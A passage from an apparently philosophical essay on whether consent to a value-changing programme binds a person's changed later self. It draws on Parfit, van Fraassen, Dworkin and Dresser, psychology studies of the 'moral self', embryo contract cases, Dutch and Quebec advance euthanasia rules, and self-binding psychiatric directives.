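Although later approval cannot stand in for consent, Mara might still consent now because she trusts her later self's judgement. For beliefs, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that would make such trust a requirement of rationality:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

Here P_now is the probability a person now gives something, P_later is the probability she will give it later, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". So, supposing that tomorrow she will be 80 per cent sure of rain on Sunday, she should be 80 per cent sure of it now. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 30 per cent sure tomorrow, she should be 60 per cent sure today. This makes sense if she will have seen a better forecast by tomorrow.

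David Christensen's counterexample is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose Mara knows she is about to take it and that in an hour she will be 99 per cent sure she can fly. The principle would require her to be 99 per cent sure now, which is absurd. She should defer to a later self who has learned something, but she would learn nothing about flying from the drug.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, discusses a similar principle for desires. How desirable something is to a person now should equal how desirable she expects it to be to her later, averaged over the possibilities:

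Des_now(X) = E_now[Des_later(X)]

Arntzenius gives the example of someone who gets orange juice from a stand every morning. Today he would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead in two days, but he knows that tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to change back. The merchant can take 20 cents from him and still give him orange juice. Arntzenius admits that the customer could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but something still seems wrong with his preferences.

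The principle allows people to foresee that their tastes will change. Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, which covers changes caused by learning new facts. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares your beliefs and basic desires, then learns something and can only give you advice. You should follow the friend's advice, and a later self who has only learned more is like that friend. But Mara's later self may have different basic desires, in which case this argument does not apply to her.

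A blog post called *Desire Reflection* states the principle in the same form as van Fraassen's: D_now(A | D_later(A) = x) = x. It argues that the principle for beliefs implies the one for desires if the later desire will be a rational response to new information. The post calls such restrictions "no-knocks-on-the-head" constraints. A programme that changes what Mara cares about for its own sake may not meet them, even if it does not injure her.

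Suppose Mara ignores these restrictions and defers completely. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she will later value the programme's outcome at 10, and a 0.3 chance that she will value it at 2. She should then value it now at:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

If, by her present values, she rates the outcome at 3 and staying as she is at 6, deferring to her changed self would reverse her decision. But the same calculation applies to a persuasive sect. If the sect has a 0.95 chance of making her value membership at 10 and a 0.05 chance of leaving her valuing it at 2, the expected value of joining is 9.6. The more reliably a process wins people over, the higher it scores, so complete deference favours skilled brainwashers over an honest clinic.

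Mara could defer only as far as she trusts the process. Let *t* be the probability that her later valuation will be worth following. If it is not worth following, she keeps her present score of 3. The outcome then has a value of:

7.6*t* + 3(1 − *t*) = 3 + 4.6*t*

This is more than 6 only if *t* is above about 0.65. If Mara gives the sect a *t* of 0.05, its score falls from 9.6 to 3.33. The formula is crude because it assumes that the likely valuations are the same whether or not the process is sound. But it shows how much depends on *t*, and Mara cannot use her expected approval to set *t*.

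### What could earn her trust

Mara could check whether the programme changes people's values in response to reasons. If she comes to care more about strangers because she has learned how they live, her new concern should depend on what she learned. If she had learned that they were doing well, she would have changed less, or in another way. A drug that would make her care about them whatever she learned fails this test, even if caring about them is right. The clinic could run a version of the test by giving clients good arguments on different sides and seeing whether the quality of the arguments makes any difference. But this is much easier to check for facts than for values, because someone has to decide which arguments are good, and people with different values will often disagree.

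Mara could also ask whether the clinic manipulates its clients. It should not deceive, threaten or exhaust them, or cut them off from people who disagree. Pettigrew's cases suggest that clients also need other ways of thinking, and enough freedom to reach a conclusion the clinic would not like. Mara can check much of this before she signs, for example by asking to meet clients who argued with the staff and finding out whether any of them finished the programme with their faith intact. If she finds no manipulation, she has one less reason to distrust the clinic, but its results could still be bad, because an honest process can lead people astray, as a sincere but mistaken teacher does.

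Approval from people who have not been through the programme would be independent in a way that Mara's own later approval would not. Her sister's opinion would be worth something, because the clinic has not changed her sister. But if her sister shares Mara's faith and her indifference to strangers, she may reject the new values for the same reasons Mara would now. People with varied values would be better judges, especially if Mara asks them about the clinic's methods as well as its results. If believers and atheists both thought the clinic treated arguments about religion fairly, that would be better evidence than the gratitude of a thousand former clients. But they might disagree, and Mara would then have to decide whose opinion to trust.

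## Whether the changed person is still the one who consented

Mara's sister might meet her after the programme and say that this woman is not Mara. If that were literally true, Mara's agreement at 40 would have been about somebody else's life, and she may have had no right to give it.

### Being the same person and being like her

When people say that a man is "not the same person" since his divorce, they mean that his character has changed, but they still think he is the same individual. Philosophers call being one and the same individual "numerical identity" and distinguish it from similarity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines an exact replica of himself. He can talk to it, and it feels nothing when he pinches himself, so there seem to be two people. Someone can also remain the same individual despite great changes, as when a woman of 80 points to a photograph of a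 baby and truthfully says "that's me".

Accounts of what makes someone the same individual over time fall into two broad groups. Biological accounts rely on the survival of one living body. Matsumura (2014) notes in *Binding Future Selves* that they can explain why someone in a permanent vegetative state still seems to be the person her family knew. Psychological accounts rely on chains of memories, beliefs, desires and other mental features. They owe much to John Locke, who separated personal identity from biological identity and tied it to consciousness (*Personal Identity and Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the clinic leaves Mara's body and memories intact, including her memory of signing the form, she probably counts as the same individual on either kind of account.

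Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) gives a reason to think this does not settle the matter. It describes direct psychological links, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. "Connectedness" means that such links hold between two times, and it can be strong or weak. "Continuity" means that an overlapping chain of such links joins the two times. Someone who has forgotten a day in her childhood has no connection of memory with it, but she has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, she remembered the day before.

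Suppose, for simplicity, that 90 per cent of a person's links survive each year. Each year is then closely connected to the next and the chain never breaks, but after 20 years only about 12 per cent of the original links remain.

Parfit compares people with nations. Once historians know how far England's people and political system continued after the Norman Conquest, they have no further fact to discover about whether the nation survived. On what he calls the Complex View, the same is true of people. On the Simple View, being the same person is a deep further fact that holds either completely or not at all. Someone who accepts the Complex View may find it natural to divide a life into successive selves, much as historians divide medieval England from later periods. A "later self" in this sense need not be a numerically different person.

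Parfit also assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, the claim that it matters less is more plausible. A convict who has little connection with the man who committed the crime decades ago might therefore deserve less punishment, just as an accomplice might deserve less. Parfit says the Complex View makes such conclusions more plausible, but he doesn't claim that it proves them.

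### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example of successive selves is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

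In middle age the Russian asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Normally the person who received a promise can waive it, unless something clouds his judgement. A smoker who made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, for example, cannot cancel the promise by begging for one. But the Russian is calm and of sound mind. Parfit thinks his wife might still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and only he could release her. It would be as if she had promised a man who has since died that she would help his children.

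Parfit adds that a person can promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves, since people can promise to help anyone. But if she promises that all her own later selves will help, it is plausible to reply that she can bind only her present self.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this principle against the example. If one self cannot bind another, the young Russian had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. His wife has presumably changed too, and the twenty or so years that Beck supposes have passed may be enough to weaken or even end her promise. And if her husband's change of ideals amounts to his death, she is now his widow, not the wife whose consent the document requires.

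Beck's more serious point is that the older husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, projects and character traits. His wife made her promise to the whole man, so he should keep some power to release her from it. She also keeps some duty to refuse him, and Beck says it is unclear whether his power and her duty cancel out.

The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks how the Russian changes matters more. Beck's *Going Narrative* (2008) describes her alternative versions of the story, in which wealth does not corrupt him. He might learn that his comrades are corrupt, or come to see his youthful socialism as well-meaning but naive. He would still feel the force of his old ideals, even though other considerations outweighed them. Schechtman calls this "empathic access" and thinks such a man could survive the change. Beck is not convinced. He argues that someone can be closely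 connected to an earlier self without having any sympathy for it. He cringes at what he did at 16, and thinks he could not cringe without a close connection to his younger self.

Beck's objection is good if the question is whether Mara survives, but Schechtman's idea may still help with the question of how well she can take her old values into account after she changes. If Mara lost her faith but could still feel why prayer had mattered to her, she could consider those values when deciding what to do next. She could do much less for them if she only remembered that she used to pray.

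Other critics accept Parfit's account of identity but deny that it should affect practical decisions. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, describes their Kantian argument that people have good practical reasons to set the account aside when they deliberate. Mara, for example, could hardly make plans if she thought a stranger would carry them out. Anomaly thinks these replies fail. They also help Mara less than they help most people, because she has to decide whether to replace the values she would be planning for.

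### The dilemma for Mara's consent

If the changed Mara really is someone else, then Mara has agreed to end her own life and hand over her body, home and son to a stranger. Feinberg might say that Mara's life was hers to give up, but nobody can normally consent to treatment on behalf of another competent adult. The newcomer did not exist when Mara signed, so nobody could have asked her, and she may be glad to be alive. But once she exists, she has as much right as anyone to refuse the remaining sessions.

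If the changed Mara is the same person, Mara has disposed only of her own life. But then the woman who asks the clinic to stop halfway through, or to give her back her faith afterwards, is the patient who signed the form. She has a patient's usual right to withdraw, so her later wishes have a claim to be heard. (Families face a similar conflict when someone with dementia seems content with a life she once said she would not want.)

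The clinic might be tempted to treat Mara as the same person before and after the change when it asks her to keep to the agreement and pay the bill, but as a different person if somebody complained that she had lost everything she loved. It could then conveniently reply that the woman who loved those things no longer exists.

The view that Mara is the same person after the change is easier to defend than the view that she is a different one, and it undermines her original consent less. Being the same person doesn't invalidate her agreement but lets her withdraw it, although she may not want to after the change.

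### Consent that weakens by degrees

A compromise is possible if connectedness matters by degrees. Mara's consent would have full authority at the start of the programme and lose authority as her connections with her 40-year-old self weakened.

Suppose there are ten sessions, and each one leaves her with 95 per cent of the connections she still had. After *n* sessions the proportion left is 0.95ⁿ. If her original consent can authorise another session only while at least 70 per cent remain, it lasts through the seventh:

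- after six sessions, 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735, so the seventh may go ahead
- after seven sessions, 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.698, so the eighth needs new consent

This reflects the idea that early consent counts for something but cannot cover everything. The 70 per cent figure is arbitrary, but the clinic needs some figure because it must decide whether to hold the eighth session.

Deciding how the clinic should count connections is even harder. Mara will probably still speak the same languages, recognise her friends and remember her childhood, so if every link counts equally, the programme may barely affect the total. The young Russian would have given his ideals more weight, because he thought losing them would be the end of him. If Mara at 40 feels the same about her faith, losing it could bring the total close to zero. The later Mara may think her faith was never so central. The change they are trying to measure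 would then have made them disagree about how connected they are.

The compromise would also weaken other long-term commitments if it were applied generally. Beck complains that nobody in Parfit's world could sincerely make a long-term promise. Defenders of the compromise could limit it to consent, arguing that other people rely on promises, whereas consent mainly protects the person who gives it. That seems reasonable, but patients can already withdraw consent to invasive treatment even if they haven't changed, so nobody needs to measure Mara's connectedness if she asks to stop. The compromise matters in practice mainly when she does not ask, because it may require the clinic to seek her permission again.

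The compromise could also leave Mara with less protection. Suppose that at 40 she made the clinic promise never to weaken her love for her son, even if she later asked it to. If all her instructions lose authority as her connectedness to her earlier self weakens, this one does too. But if the clinic made its promise to Mara as she was at 40, then on Parfit's way of thinking about the Russian, the same weak connectedness prevents the changed Mara from releasing the clinic.

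### What makes someone seem like a different person

Philosophers' judgements about the Russian depend partly on whether he seems to have survived, and psychologists have studied what produces this impression. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with Americans. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Depending on the version, he is mentally unchanged or has lost one thing: the ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants rated the statement that the patient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

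The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when Jim could not recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires. It was above the neutral point of 4 only when he had lost his conscience, at 4.8.

In another experiment, 209 people considered pills that would each permanently remove one of 62 traits, and rated from 0 to 100 how much each pill would change a person. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's "true self". Moral traits again had the largest effect.

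| Type of trait | Average change from a pill (%) | Average change in the old friend (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |
| Basic cognition | not tested separately | 38.1 |

In the remaining experiments, participants judged which traits would follow a soul into a new body or survive reincarnation, and moral traits again came first. Some of the individual pills are close to Mara's case. The pill that removed religious piety scored 52.1 and the one that removed the ability to play the piano scored 29.5, which suggests that her acquaintances would think losing her faith changed her more than losing her music.

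These stories were imaginary, but the same researchers also surveyed people who had watched someone change. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated whether the patient was still the same person underneath on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease and 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The three groups did not differ significantly in how far the illness interfered with daily life.

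The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effects of different symptoms. With the other factors held constant, a change of one standard deviation in moral traits went with a change of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity. Language loss had a small effect of 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. However, the same person rated both the patient's moral traits and the patient's identity, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband might have judged his character more harshly as a result.

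Both studies also asked participants about other people, but Mara has to judge herself. Strohminger and Nichols say it remains an open question whether moral traits matter as much when people judge themselves.

### Whether the answers are about identity at all

The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that this research confuses identity with similarity. Someone who says that Jim is no longer Jim may mean only that he is very unlike his old self. Participants could easily answer in this sense because the experiments asked for answers on a scale from 0 to 100, which suits similarity better than numerical identity. Relatives who call a patient a stranger still visit him as their father or husband.

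Repeating the original experiments cannot answer this objection, although their results seem reliable. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, reported a successful replication that also compared morality with ideology and religion. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* reports a study of losing one's morality or memory that was designed to address Starmans and Bloom's criticism. Questions about duties may help, because a debt to Jim is still owed to him however much he changes. But they may not completely separate becoming a different person from becoming a very changed one, since people could also think they owe less to a friend who has turned cruel.

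Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports a study based on the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his skull in 1848 and whose friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". In one version of the story Gage changed for the worse, and in another he changed for the better. To make the question clearer, Tobia included two characters in both versions: Art, who said that Gage was different in some respects but still the same person, and Bart, who disagreed. Participants showed on a scale from 1 to 7 whom they agreed with. Their answers depended on the direction of the change as well as its size, and deterioration made Gage seem less like the same person.

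Tobia suspected that the case of the Russian nobleman owes some of its effect to the man changing for the worse. LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* describes an experiment he ran with a second version, in which the young man has anti-socialist ideals. Such a man might make his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, then want to share it with them in middle age. Many readers who thought the wife in the original case should keep her promise will be less sure that this one should, although both husbands have lost ideals they once thought essential.

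Even an improvement can make someone seem like a different person. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols found that moral changes, for better or worse, disrupted perceived identity more than memory loss did. The changed person's own view may also matter. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's paper, Jennifer Rowe suggested that people might be more willing to see Gage as the same person after the change if he consciously embraced his new character. Mara probably would embrace hers, but the clinic would have helped produce that attitude.

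### Better by whose lights

Tobia's finding is a problem for using identity to decide whether Mara's consent still counts. People need a standard to judge whether she has improved or deteriorated, and they tend to use their own. Lee and Feldman (2025) describe research by George Newman and colleagues, which found that people see morally good behaviour as a better reflection of someone's true self. Strohminger and Nichols cite evidence that these judgements vary with the moral beliefs of the person making them.

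If Mara loses her faith during the programme and starts giving most of her income to strangers, her priest may say that the real Mara is gone, while a friend who runs a charity may say that she has finally become herself. They could agree about every memory, belief and habit that had changed. Their disagreement would be about which values are better, though they put it in terms of who she is.

The clinic therefore cannot defend Mara's original consent by arguing that the programme improved her and so she is still the same person, since that assumes the clinic's view of improvement. Mara's church also cannot invalidate her consent by arguing that losing her faith made her someone else, unless it has a reason other than disapproving of the change.

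### Different selves in contract law

Contract law normally binds people to agreements they have come to regret. Matsumura identifies an exception in disputes about matters such as frozen embryos and parenthood, where American judges have treated a person whose preferences have changed almost as a different person. Matsumura calls this reasoning the "different selves rationale".

In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), a husband and wife had signed fertility clinic forms saying that she would receive their frozen embryos if they separated. When they divorced, he objected. The highest court in Massachusetts found no binding agreement and added that it would not have enforced even a clear one that forced someone to become a parent. New Jersey's supreme court went further in 2001, ruling that either party could change their mind until the embryos were used or destroyed. Iowa's supreme court took a similar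 position in 2003. In an earlier case, a Pennsylvania court refused to enforce a couple's agreement to raise their children as Jews, partly to protect people's freedom to change their convictions.

An article by the legal scholar Anthony Kronman provides a theoretical basis for these decisions. He distinguishes disappointment, when a sensible bargain turns out badly, from regret, when a person's goals have changed so much that the bargain no longer makes sense to him. A religious conversion could have this effect. Kronman thinks that forcing such a person to perform services he promised would be a kind of self-enslavement, but that he could still have to pay damages.

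Matsumura rejects the different selves rationale. The husband's promise about the embryos and his later refusal both concerned whether he would become a father, so his change cannot explain why the refusal should override the promise. It is also unclear why the rationale should apply only to intimate matters, or why people may choose sterilisation despite the risk of regret but may not make binding agreements about embryos. Matsumura prefers narrative theories of identity, in which people can make even large changes part of one continuing life story. On that view, keeping an old commitment can help connect the parts of a life.

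This criticism is persuasive, but it does not mean a court should force Mara to finish the programme. A court could treat her as the same person throughout, require her to pay what she owed, and still let her leave. Kronman's distinction between paying damages and performing a personal service would support that result. She could not argue that her change of values was unforeseen, since it was what she had agreed to buy.

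The different selves rationale would be most troubling if Mara had made the clinic promise to restore her old values and then, after the programme, told it not to. A court that always followed the later self's wishes would excuse the clinic from its promise because of a preference the clinic had helped to create. The fertility clinics in the embryo cases, by contrast, had not set out to change anyone's mind.

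## Advance directives and self-binding directives

If Mara doesn't want to leave such a dispute to a court, she could write an advance directive before the programme begins. This is an instruction about treatment that someone gives while competent and that applies once they no longer are. An advance directive makes the earlier self's values govern the later self, whereas a blank cheque gives authority to whoever comes out of the process. Both raise the question of which self decides when the two disagree, which doctors and judges already have to answer for people with dementia or severe mental illness.

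### Margo and her directive

A medical student named Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She told him she was reading mysteries, but he noticed that her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She painted much the same picture again and again, and she loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever met.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supposed that Margo, a cheerful woman with dementia, had signed a directive years earlier, while competent, asking doctors not to treat any life-threatening illness she caught after developing the condition. She now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would probably save her. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* grants that withholding them may seem cruel when she is so cheerful, but reports Dworkin's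 view that ignoring her directive would be crueller.

The first of Dworkin's two arguments for this concerns autonomy. He thought we let people make their own decisions, including foolish ones, so that they can shape their lives by their own character and convictions. Margo can still choose a sandwich, but she can no longer shape her life in this way, so the only such decision left to respect is her earlier one.

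Dworkin's other argument concerns what is good for Margo. He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things, from critical interests, which concern what gives a life its point. Bae illustrates the difference with golf in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. Someone who plays for fun does not think that people who dislike golf are making a mistake, but she would think her life had gone worse without closeness to her children, even if she had never missed it. Dworkin held that critical interests generally matter more, and that a person still has them after she has forgotten them. If Margo believed that a long dementia would spoil the life she had made, then on his view it is better for her to die of the pneumonia, however much she enjoys her life now.

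The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that the person in the bed is the one who would die. Margo's pleasures matter to her now, and the worries that led her to sign the directive do not. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape, since many simply take things as they come. And people who sign directives often know little about dementia. A competent patient who refuses treatment can learn more and think again, but Margo cannot revise her directive in the light of finding out that she likes her life. (Dresser made use of Parfit's doubts about identity as well, though her argument from present welfare works without them.)

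Dresser's argument is very strong when following the directive would kill a contented person, but less convincing when less is at stake. Suppose a woman who was a vegetarian on principle all her life asked her family never to let her eat meat, and now happily eats sausages in a care home. If only her present welfare counts, her request gives the staff no reason to offer her something else. Most people would think it gives them some reason, which suggests that earlier values keep a little authority even over someone who no longer holds them.

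Another reply, from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, is that Dworkin underestimated what people with dementia can still do. In the excerpt from *Respecting the Margins of Agency* on the Diversity Reading List, an online guide to philosophy, she disputes two of his premises, that such patients can no longer generate critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She thinks critical interests and autonomy both depend on the ability to value things, which requires more than wanting them but less than having a plan for one's whole life. One of her examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who took pride in helping a psychologist with his research and dismissed the games at his day centre as a way of filling time. He could still distinguish what was worth doing from what was merely pleasant, even though he could not have told the story of his life.

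Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, discusses a different kind of patient, a woman who has lost any sense of her life as a whole but still cares deeply about certain things. By Jaworska's standard she can still value, even if she no longer forms new values. It is hard to tell from Firlik's description whether Margo can still value. If all she has left is enjoyment, Jaworska's argument does not apply to her, and the case for protecting her has to rest on Dresser's. Hawkins rejects the conclusion, shared by Dworkin and the philosopher Jeff McMahan, that it would be best for such a patient to die.

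Suppose Mara signs a directive at 40 telling the clinic to restore her faith if she loses it. She comes out of the programme clear-headed, happy and without religion, and asks the clinic to leave her as she is. All three writers would support her, for different reasons. Dresser's argument supports her because she is happy now, and Jaworska's because she has new values. Even Dworkin's argument gives the old directive little force, because he let Margo's earlier values govern only once she could no longer form or revise critical interests, and the changed Mara can do both.

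However, none of them was writing about a later self whose values somebody had deliberately produced. Margo became content after developing Alzheimer's disease, whereas the clinic set out to change Mara. This is a reason to take Mara's directive more seriously than the debate would suggest.

### The coffee case

Dutch courts have had to decide what a directive can authorize when the patient's present wishes are unclear. Dutch law lets a competent patient aged 16 or over write a request for euthanasia in advance. If the patient later cannot express their will, a doctor may treat it as the request the law requires, according to the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, a supplement to their guidance for doctors.

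In 2016 a nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. According to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, she had written a request for euthanasia soon after her diagnosis and amended it later. She discussed it repeatedly with her family doctor and a geriatrician, who thought her competent each time. But the request was badly worded. In the 2012 version, quoted by Pans (2022), she wanted euthanasia when she was still to some extent competent and could no longer live at home with her husband. In the 2015 version, she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right.

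She never clearly said that it was. In the nursing home she was confused, angry and frightened, cried a lot, and wandered at night. Pans describes her suffering as exceptionally severe. Her wish to die came and went, and her understanding was declining fast. The doctor did not talk to her about euthanasia and secretly put a sedative in her coffee. When the doctor gave the injection, the woman sat up. Pans leaves open whether she was resisting or merely startled.

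Prosecutors brought a criminal case, and a district court found that the doctor had acted with due care. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that finding and used the case to explain what the law requires:

- The written request must specifically ask for euthanasia in a situation where advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing their will.
- Doctors may interpret it by looking at other evidence of what the patient intended, as well as its wording.
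- They may not act on it if the patient's words or behaviour show that her actual condition is not the one the request describes.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Dementia can cause such suffering without any other illness.
- There is reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand instead of one.
- If the patient may behave unpredictably, the doctor may have reason to give medication first.

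A disciplinary tribunal had ruled more strictly that the woman's request left no room for interpretation. In its press release *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), the Supreme Court called this incorrect, although the tribunal's decision still applied to the doctor. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, thinks the verdict settled the legal debate, at least provisionally. The moral debate was wider. Some 400 Dutch doctors had joined a newspaper campaign against euthanasia for people with advanced dementia based on a written request. The campaign's slogan objected to doing it secretly.

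Dutch law combines elements of Dworkin's and Dresser's positions. It requires an earlier request, as Dworkin would, but it also requires that the patient is suffering now. It would therefore not let anyone end the life of a contented patient like Margo, whatever she had signed.

The permission to sedate a patient beforehand is harder to defend. If a patient's behaviour can show that she does not want to die, sedating her removes the last chance to observe that behaviour. The court might reply that an advanced dementia patient who flinches at a needle is probably just afraid of the needle. That may well be true, but the doctor must be confident of it before giving the sedative, and in this case the doctor had not asked.

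### Advance requests in Quebec

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID) since October 2024. An adult with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity can make one while still competent. With help from a doctor or specialist nurse, the patient describes the symptoms that should lead to MAID, then signs the request before a notary or two witnesses. The patient can name a trusted person to alert staff when those symptoms seem to have appeared. The province's Act respecting end-of-life care also sets up a register of these requests so that they are not forgotten.

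Before a request can take effect, two professionals must agree that the patient can no longer consent, repeatedly shows the symptoms described in it, and appears to be suffering unbearably without possible relief. If the patient refuses assistance in dying at that point, the staff must respect the refusal, so someone who no longer remembers signing the request can still stop it. This gives her present behaviour more protection than the Dutch ruling does.

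Demontigny, one of the first people to sign an advance request for assisted death in Quebec, described it to the Canadian news site Lethbridge News Now. She lives independently, but her short-term memory is failing. She keeps most of the conditions in her request private but says that one concerns whether she can remember her children. That condition is useful because other people can observe whether she meets it, but it leaves unclear what they should do if she forgets her children and is cheerful. Under Quebec's rules, her cheerfulness would count against going ahead.

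Quebec has approved more than 2,100 advance requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID) since its scheme began, according to The Gentle Light's *Quebec's advance-request MAID program presents a complex example for other jurisdictions*. The news site's count does not show how many of those people have since died with assistance. The scheme conflicts with federal criminal law, which still requires the patient to have capacity immediately before assistance in dying. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Survey shows support for MAID advance consent, but ethical concerns persist* notes that acting on an advance request remains an offence under the Criminal Code. Quebec has told its prosecutors not to charge doctors who follow the provincial rules.

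### Asking others to overrule you

Unlike Margo, a person in a manic episode may resist the staff's decisions and argue fluently against them. Some psychiatric patients therefore write self-binding directives, which ask clinicians to overrule the patient's later refusal. These are also called Ulysses contracts, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them.

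To make a self-binding directive, a patient who is well agrees with a clinician on the signs that a crisis is starting, such as three nights without sleep and a sudden spending spree. They write down what should then happen, perhaps a hospital stay and a particular drug, and both sign. When the signs appear, the patient may insist that she is fine and tear up her copy. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, explains that she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it, which sets it apart from an ordinary psychiatric directive. Once she recovers, she can change or revoke it.

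Timing is the main difficulty. The directive is most useful if clinicians act early, before the patient has emptied her bank account or tried to kill herself. But she may still be competent early in an episode, in which case they would be forcing treatment on a competent adult. If they wait until she has clearly lost capacity, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

The Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law explicitly provides for self-binding directives. The rules are now in its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act, in force since January 2020. The patient and the clinician responsible for her care write down when compulsory care should begin, what it should consist of and how long it may last. Even with a directive, a judge must normally authorise compulsory care.

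England and Wales have no law that makes self-binding directives binding. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a competent adult can refuse a specified treatment in advance, and doctors must usually obey, but she cannot use the Act to oblige them to treat her later. If a patient has lost capacity, those deciding for her must take account of any wishes she wrote down while she had it, so a self-binding directive would still have some influence. But a patient kept in hospital against her will is usually detained under the Mental Health Act 1983, whose criteria are mainly mental disorder and risk. A 2025 act, which takes effect in stages, encourages patients to record their wishes in "advance choice documents". These inform clinicians' decisions but do not let a patient's earlier request override her later refusal.

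### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of patients' views. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The respondents included 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. They read that some people thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea because it meant that others would respect a person's care plan even if the person stopped agreeing with it during an episode of illness. Seventy-seven per cent of them agreed that it was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent disagreed.

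The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 respondents gave in their own words. Respondents could give more than one reason. Of these people, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 per cent had experienced compulsory detention.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
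| My thinking can still be valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as prompt treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| More control, autonomy or rights | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Problems with writing or using the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Practical harms, such as unsuitable instructions | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Less autonomy, respect or rights | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Supporters said that they could not think properly during an episode and that the decisions they made when well were their real ones. Most did not base their case on danger, although some mentioned suicide. One supporter, who already had an arrangement that lets staff detain her if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." A common practical worry was that a directive would go out of date if its author changed her mind and forgot to rewrite it.

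Opponents of self-binding directives often disputed the idea that illness makes their thinking worthless. One person enjoyed being manic, and had been productive and made important life changes during episodes. This person expected psychiatrists to want to treat mania as well as depression, and did not want to agree to that. When such a patient signs a self-binding directive, it may protect a psychiatrist's view of a good life rather than their own.

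The results are good evidence that many patients would welcome the option, but they do not show how many. The response rate was under 6 per cent, counting carers as well as patients. The respondents were mostly white British women, and well educated. The question began with a statement that some people liked the idea, which may also have encouraged agreement. Few respondents can have lived under such an arrangement, so the survey cannot show whether people who endorse self-binding directives would still do so after a hospital had used one against them.

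Gergel and colleagues also compared the answers with proposals in the academic literature. One proposal would let clinicians apply a directive even while the patient was still competent. Another would give a patient's long-term values priority over those she has when ill. Most respondents seemed to assume instead that a directive should apply only once the patient had lost the capacity to decide, which they described as a distinct change that others could recognise. Concerns that staff might act before that point appeared in only 12 answers.

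This makes their support much less useful to Mara. They wanted others to overrule them when their thinking had broken down, and few suggested that an earlier self should overrule a later one who thinks clearly but cares about different things. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defends everyone's right to plan ahead, but it rejects all compulsory treatment and the assessments of capacity that support it. Many of these respondents wanted to plan for their own compulsory treatment, which the Committee's position mostly rules out.

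### A decision made with the current off

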